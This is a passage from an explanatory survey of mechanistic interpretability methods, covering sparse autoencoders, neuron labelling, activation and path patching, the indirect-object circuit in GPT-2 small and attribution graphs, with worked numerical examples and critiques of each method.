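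The comparison with the brain is also partial. Gurnee and colleagues note that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and that information in the J-space moves forward through the layers once, without the loops the theory describes in brains. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but Anthropic has released code, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

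### Sparse autoencoders

The J-lens can find only concepts that match a word in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of features, called a dictionary, from the activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses f to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. There are usually many more features than entries in x. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

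‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns.

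For example, suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are both the three directions from the earlier superposition example, 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2) and C = (−1/2, −√3/2), with no constants added. For the input (1, 0), the encoder's dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 1 × A = (1, 0), which matches the input exactly, and the penalty is λ.

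When A and B are both present, the input is (1/2, √3/2). The encoder again reads each at half strength, and the decoder returns (1/4, √3/4). This output points in the right direction but is half as long as the input, so the squared error is 1/4.

A fourth feature, D, can remove this error if it points along (1/2, √3/2) and we double all the encoder's rows and subtract 1 from each dot product before ReLU. The SAE now reconstructs A alone, B alone, C alone, and A and B together perfectly, using exactly one feature each time. When A and B occur together, only D is active, at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. Representing them with separate A and B features at full strength would give a penalty of 2λ. The SAE therefore has a lower loss with an extra feature for the combination, even though the network in this example has only three features. This means an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove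 that an SAE has found the features the network uses.

SAEs are also large. A dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B needs about 537 million weights.

### How features get their labels

The features an SAE finds are numbered but unlabeled. A language model often writes the labels shown on sites like Neuronpedia, based on the passages that activate each feature most strongly. To test a label, software has a second language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, then compares the predictions with the real activations. The same procedure works for neurons.

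Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a rough description is often enough. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, the description "place names in the American West" might also pass.

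They also used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's activations, token by token, where the neuron was strongly active. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activations undid 73% of the harm that a replacement could undo. This is stronger evidence, although the test leaves out weak activations.

A label based on what activates a neuron can leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John" on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found this effect by applying the J-lens to the vector that the neuron adds to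 the residual stream.

### How SAE features mislead

Barez and colleagues include dead, duplicated, split, absorbed and unstable features among the main failure modes of SAEs. A dead feature never activates, so it wastes space in the dictionary. Duplicated features have nearly the same direction and meaning, so measuring the strength of only one underestimates how strongly the concept is present.

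Splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides a feature. A small SAE might have one feature for cities, while a larger one has separate features for Texan cities, European capitals and ports. All of these can be useful, but the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of the concepts in the model.

Absorption is more dangerous for anyone using a feature as a detector. Suppose an SAE has one feature for Texan cities and another for Dallas. When the text mentions Dallas, both should be active, but the SAE can reduce its penalty by building "Texan city" into the direction of the Dallas feature and leaving the "Texan city" feature off. That feature then responds to Houston and Austin but not to Dallas. Its label looks right, and the passages that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

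Features also depend on the random seed that sets an SAE's starting values, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. A researcher who makes a claim about a particular feature can train several SAEs with different seeds and check whether a close match appears in each. A feature that appears only once may still be useful, but it is weak evidence about the categories the model uses.

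Replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of it makes the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best SAEs of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated curves of performance against computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the right curve is hard to find, though he still thought SAEs could be useful. Bushnaq's broader point was that a small increase in prediction error can mean a large loss of ability, because good and very good models differ only slightly on that measure.

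### Decoders that answer in words

Some newer methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of listing its features. One is the activation oracle, a copy of a model retrained to answer questions about an activation. To train it, researchers save activations from prompts for which they know the answers, such as a message from an angry customer. They insert an activation into the copy in place of a filler token, ask "Is the writer angry?", and adjust the weights until the copy gives the right answer. Anyone can then ask the oracle new questions without collecting examples for each one, as they would have to for a probe.

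That training requires known answers, but researchers most want to ask about things they don't know, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. A natural language autoencoder can be trained without known answers. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training favours descriptions that lead to a closer match. This resembles an SAE with text in the middle instead of a list of features. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its activations into text this way, and believes that plain-language methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

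Donnelly and colleagues tested an activation oracle on a question with a known answer, and it could not reliably predict when their model would write "§". An oracle's answer can also be true but misleading. Suppose a researcher inserts an activation from the Dallas prompt and asks which state the model is thinking of. If the oracle answers "Texas", the researcher cannot tell from that answer whether the activation represents Texas or only Dallas, with the oracle supplying the state from its own knowledge.

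A natural language autoencoder's description can include a false detail that hardly affects the reconstruction, or leave out something important that makes up a small part of the activation. Because training rewards only how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, the two models could also come to give certain words shared meanings that a human reader would not guess.

Researchers can check for some of these faults by changing the activation. If they replace "spider" with "ant" in the activation and the description still mentions a spider, the decoder is probably relying on something else. They can also give another language model the same question and the original prompt, but no activations. If it does equally well, the decoder's answers are not evidence that it reads anything beyond what is in the prompt.

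### Cammarata's case for neurons

SAEs became popular because researchers thought superposition made single neurons too muddled to study. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped establish this view as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In October 2026, he argued in a widely read essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that this view was mostly a mistake. He thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

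Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, the image network studied in *Zoom In*. That paper's example of superposition was a car feature that spreads into several dog-detecting neurons, supposedly so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it from those neurons. He never saw a second example and knows of no published one. He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes it detects a V shape that both have, a kind of subtle likeness that *Zoom In* had ruled out.

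Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should instead have had neurons that combined unrelated things.

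Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In a modern MLP, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and its sign determines whether the neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and treats the two separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

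Researchers got far worse results in 2023. Anthropic found that the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. The new audit used different models, tools and scoring, so comparing the figures does not show how much neurons themselves have changed.

The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says many neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings developed from a single meaning, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He can observe this by following a neuron through training, but someone who sees only the finished neuron could easily invent a similar chain between unrelated things. An audit should therefore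 also include random directions for comparison. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, make such a comparison in their companion paper to the essay. Cammarata also warns against relying too heavily on a single score.

### How the argument has held up

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model needs its weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the others, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

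*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply with new data, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four standard (dense) families tested, though only 1.4-fold in Granite.

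inneratom-ai also pointed out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert and ranked all the active neurons together, staying within the limit took 12% of them, compared with the original 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on the model in Goodfire's paper, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

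Shone and Dunlap study neurons through their outputs. A neuron that activates on unrelated inputs causes less confusion if it adds only one concept at a time to the residual stream. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was spread over many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to it.

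Superposition may still matter in the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it there, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the need for compression. Its 458,752 MLP neurons all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so at least some of their output vectors must overlap. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still need probes, lenses or SAEs to read the stream.

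Neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

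testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques work on closed models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

Other critics doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding a whole model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports the views of two. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

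The objection is strongest for complex behaviour. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading their labels at one second each would take about 79 hours and would not explain how the neurons work together. But AI agents can read much faster, and a particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons. In November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay, the research group Transluce showed that a circuit made of neurons can be both small and faithful to what the network computes, as inneratom-ai acknowledge.

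## Finding which parts cause a behaviour

Researchers test whether a model uses its representation of "Texas" to answer "Austin" by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its answer. Their standard method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another.

### Three runs and a score

The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a number that measures it. For the Dallas prompt, a good choice is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Olympia". The researcher then writes two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt has "Seattle" instead of "Dallas". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

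Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The software runs the clean prompt and saves the activations. It runs the corrupted prompt and records the logit difference. Then it runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one activation with the saved clean one. The result is a score:

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

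Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and restoring one MLP's output raises it from −1 to 2. The score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so restoring this output recovers three quarters of the difference between the prompts. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other MLP and attention head.

Patching the residual stream layer by layer shows where information travels. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the city's position, so restoring the stream there gives a score of exactly 1. After the last layer, only the stream at "is" affects the prediction. If the score at the city's position drops between layers 15 and 20 while the score at "is" rises, attention heads in those layers are probably moving the information from the city's position to "is".

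The scores of different components don't have to add up to 1. For example, if one component passes everything to another, restoring either can give a score of 1. Barez and colleagues also warn that scores can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that they become unreliable when the clean and corrupted results are nearly equal.

### Choosing the prompts and the measure

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model recalls a landmark's location, while pairing it with an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. In the Dallas–Seattle pair, a component that recognises a request for a capital would score close to zero, even if the model could not answer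 without it.

*reward-lens* (2026) introduces a library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. People train these models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so researchers already have pairs to patch between.

The result also depends on the measure, because the same change in logits can produce a large or small change in probability. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right one from 50% to 88% if the model was undecided, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% if it was already confident. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the model's top answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

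The logit difference is flawed too, because it can give a positive score to a patch that only breaks the model. If the patch makes the logits for "Austin" and "Olympia" equal, the difference moves from −1 to 0 and the score is 0.25. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals the problem.

### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers can also ablate a component, but they have to choose a value to replace its output. Suppose a head writes 11 to one entry of the residual stream when the city is in Texas and 9 when it is in Washington.

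| Method | Replacement | Value in this example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | Later layers may rely on a value near 10, so the damage may have nothing to do with states |
| Mean ablation | The average over a set of prompts | 10 | The average may be a value the network never produces, and averaging over Texan cities alone gives 11, which removes nothing |
| Resample ablation | The value from another prompt | 9, from the Seattle prompt | It keeps whatever the two prompts share, so a Houston prompt gives 11 and changes nothing |

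Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired prompts in most situations, partly because these prompts keep the activations closer to values the network normally produces. Zero ablation is mainly useful when no sensible pair exists.

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. An influential 2022 study did this and concluded that models recall facts mostly in their early and middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and found a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in another subject instead of adding noise, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, though they don't conclude that the original result was an illusion. In another test, noise made a head that helps with a task look harmful.

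### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give opposite results, using an example in which two components feed a third.

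| How the third component works | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect | The behaviour fails |
| It needs only one of them | The behaviour returns | No effect |

Someone who ran only one kind of test could therefore miss both A and B. Restoring a late component can also make it seem less dependent on earlier components than it is, because its saved activation already reflects what they all computed on the clean prompt.

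### Path patching and attribution patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. If the answer changes, the head might have affected the logits directly, or it might have acted through a later head. Path patching separates these by changing only one connection, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
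3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

The change in the logit difference measures the effect of that connection. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form about 9,500 pairs across different layers. One automated method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose effect falls below a threshold, but it needs a separate run for each connection it tests.

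Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the measure

If an activation is 2 higher on the clean prompt and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a vector, the software multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Barez and colleagues note that two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect of every connection in the network. This makes it feasible to screen all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

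The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in the activation. Suppose an activation feeds a neuron that stays off until its input exceeds 1, and the input is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the real patch would switch the neuron on. Some newer versions reduce this error by averaging gradients at several points between the two runs. Real patches are still worth running to confirm the most important results.

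### Steering as a test of sufficiency

Patching inserts an activation that the network produced on a real prompt. Steering adds a direction v at a strength α that the researcher chooses, so the activation h becomes h + αv. If adding a "Texas" direction to the activations on a prompt about Seattle changes the answer to "Austin", that direction is sufficient to produce the answer in that context.

As with the three neurons that turned "truth" into "lie", this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Researchers can compare the result with those from random directions of the same length, and try several strengths. They can also remove the direction while the model processes ordinary Dallas prompts. If "Austin" becomes less likely, the model probably depends on the direction.

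### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

The best-known circuit in a language model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained most of how GPT-2 small does this in terms of 26 of its attention heads.

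They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a stricter measure and reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because a prediction that is neither name then counts as a mistake.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They then worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits to find the heads that write the answer, then used it again to find the heads that influence those. They sorted these heads into seven groups.

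| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word, "to", and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
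| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names too, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. ("S" stands for the subject, John.)

Wang and colleagues also tested what individual groups of heads do. The name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59. When the researchers calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

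The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other its first position. Wang and colleagues reversed each signal by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. The heads mainly steer the name movers away from the position where the repeated name first appeared.

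They judged the whole circuit on three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.
- **Completeness.** If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do equal harm. It usually did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group. But a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.
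- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference in some test.

A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. But the simpler circuit matched the model less closely than the full circuit did when the researchers removed heads at random or by group. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

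The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again instead gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

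### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Eight heads that had previously contributed little wrote the missing name instead, and one of the negative heads started to help. Wang and colleagues suggest this may come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

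Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what a removed part had contributed. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference and later components replace 1.4 of that, removing the head lowers the total by only 0.6. A researcher looking for effects above 1 would miss the head.

Path patching from the head to the logits avoids much of this problem because it freezes the later heads, so they cannot compensate. Removing several similar heads together can also reveal the backup heads. Zhang and Nanda tried to find the same circuit by patching one head at a time, but with the logit difference as their measure, they detected only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

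### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Another weakness of a circuit made of heads is that each head may do many unrelated jobs on other prompts. Attribution graphs use features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's version of this method, which starts with a transcoder.

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

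a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

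Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder with 10 million features to build one for an 18-layer model. It produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Errors in the predicted outputs accumulate from layer to layer.

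To study one prompt, the researchers make a local replacement model. They add back the exact difference between each predicted MLP output and the real one, and they freeze the attention weightings and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run. The output on that prompt is identical to the original model's, but the correction guarantees this match, so it doesn't prove that the two models compute the output in the same way.

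### Reading an attribution graph

Freezing those values makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5.

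The finished graph has the prompt's tokens at the bottom, the possible next tokens at the top, and features and error terms in between. A reader usually starts from the answer and follows the strongest connections down. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes those with little influence on the answer. The default settings keep about a tenth of the features and other points in the graph, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

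Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in layer 1, but it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. If the original model has this loop, the shorter graph misrepresents the model.

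The graphs also don't show why a head attends where it does. This gap is serious for the circuit in GPT-2 small, because its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The graph contained both the two-step route through "Texas" that Amodei describes and a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin".

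To test whether the real model works this way, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude itself, using labels and groups they had fixed in advance. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude no longer answered with a capital.

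Next they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude uses a representation of the state to produce its answer. But the suppression was unusually strong, pushing features to negative multiples of their normal values instead of to zero, so the size of the effects is a poor measure of how much each group normally contributes.

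Some interventions match the graph less closely. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found one route that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

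Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even those reveal only a small part of what the model does.

More systematic tests of the method gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly the graphs linked pairs of features with how much removing the first feature in each pair affected the second. These measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

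### Public tools and results from 2026

Outsiders couldn't repeat the Claude experiments, but in May 2025 Anthropic released tools for applying the method to open models. According to *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025), two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the code. The code had already worked on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Users can make a graph on Neuronpedia's website, or use the *circuit-tracer* library to alter features and see how the model's answer changes.

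The library needs a transcoder for the model being studied, and training one can be expensive. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Large graphs also use a lot of memory, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates connections for only the 7,500 most influential features.

Researchers have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that accepts images, although human experts still had to work out the final circuits from the graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to image generators, including two versions of FLUX.1, and found that as an image took shape, the main influence shifted from the part of the network that processes the prompt to the part that processes the image. *DifFRACT* also used the graphs to choose which features to change when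 correcting a model's colour biases. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this worked more often and did less damage than choosing features that tend to be active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that few circuits are all three of small, necessary and sufficient. They also describe newer gradient methods that can find a circuit for a single prompt written in ordinary language, whereas earlier ones mostly needed many similar prompts.

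Some of the broadest recent evidence comes from ordinary patching and mean ablation. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 20,000 pairs of logic puzzles such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where "¬" means "not". Changing B to True changes the answer from True to False.

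In all four models, ablating the facts did the most harm in the early layers, ablating the expression in the middle layers, and ablating the final question in the late layers. Patching showed that the important information collects at the tokens that end each part, such as the "False" after B. When Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, the stages stayed in the same order, so their order does not simply follow that of the text.

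These models are still far from the frontier, as Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Chen and colleagues also analysed only the pairs for which a model answered both puzzles correctly, so the results describe how the models reason when they succeed, but not why they make mistakes. With the facts first, those pairs made up 75.4% of the total for Qwen3-8B but only 35.1% for Mistral-7B.

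## Checking whether an explanation is right

A circuit or feature label is a hypothesis about how a network works, and the experiment that suggested it is seldom a rigorous test. A label can fit the twenty passages it was based on and fail on the next one. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. For example, an auditor who trusts a wrong explanation might approve a model that needed more testing.

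Researchers have no agreed standard of proof. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms, and they cite recent calls for such claims to be reproducible and possible to disprove. In the meantime, a reviewer can ask for six checks.

| Check | What the researcher does | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Runs the circuit or replacement in place of the full model and compares the outputs | A mechanism that does not produce the behaviour |
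| Completeness | Removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compares the damage | Backup or parallel mechanisms that the explanation leaves out |
| Minimality | Removes each part of the circuit in turn | Parts that contribute nothing |
| Prediction | Says in advance what will happen on new inputs or after new interventions | An explanation that fits only the original prompts |
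| Stability | Repeats the analysis with other random seeds, wordings and settings | A result that depends on an arbitrary choice |
| Baseline | Tries a simpler method on the same task, and the same method on a network with random weights | A method that adds nothing, or one that finds structure everywhere |

Wang and colleagues tested the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and it did worst on completeness.

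### Faithfulness scores that flatter

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and is 2.5 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. Even a poor reconstruction can score high on this test, because replacing the activations with zeros damages the model's predictions so badly.

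Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, made this objection in a reply to Bushnaq, and said such scores give misleadingly big numbers. Gao also wanted a separate measure of whether people can say exactly when a feature will be active. If the label is "Texan cities", a mention of a Texan city should be sufficient and necessary for the feature to activate, so the label fails if the feature stays off for Dallas (not sufficient) or activates on Denver (not necessary). A dictionary can reconstruct activations very accurately and still do badly on this measure.

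### Two circuits for one behaviour

A network can have more than one perfectly faithful explanation. Suppose a small network answers "yes" when exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. It has four neurons, its score is half of ("either" − "both" + "only A" + "only B"), and it answers "yes" if the score is above 1/4.

| A | B | "Either" | "Both" | "Only A" | "Only B" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
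| False | False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False | True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True | True | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher keeps "either" and "both" and sets the other two neurons to zero. The scores become 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so every answer is still right. Another researcher keeps only "only A" and "only B" and gets the same four scores. Both circuits are faithful. They are also minimal, because removing any neuron from either one produces a wrong answer. But they share no neurons and describe different algorithms.

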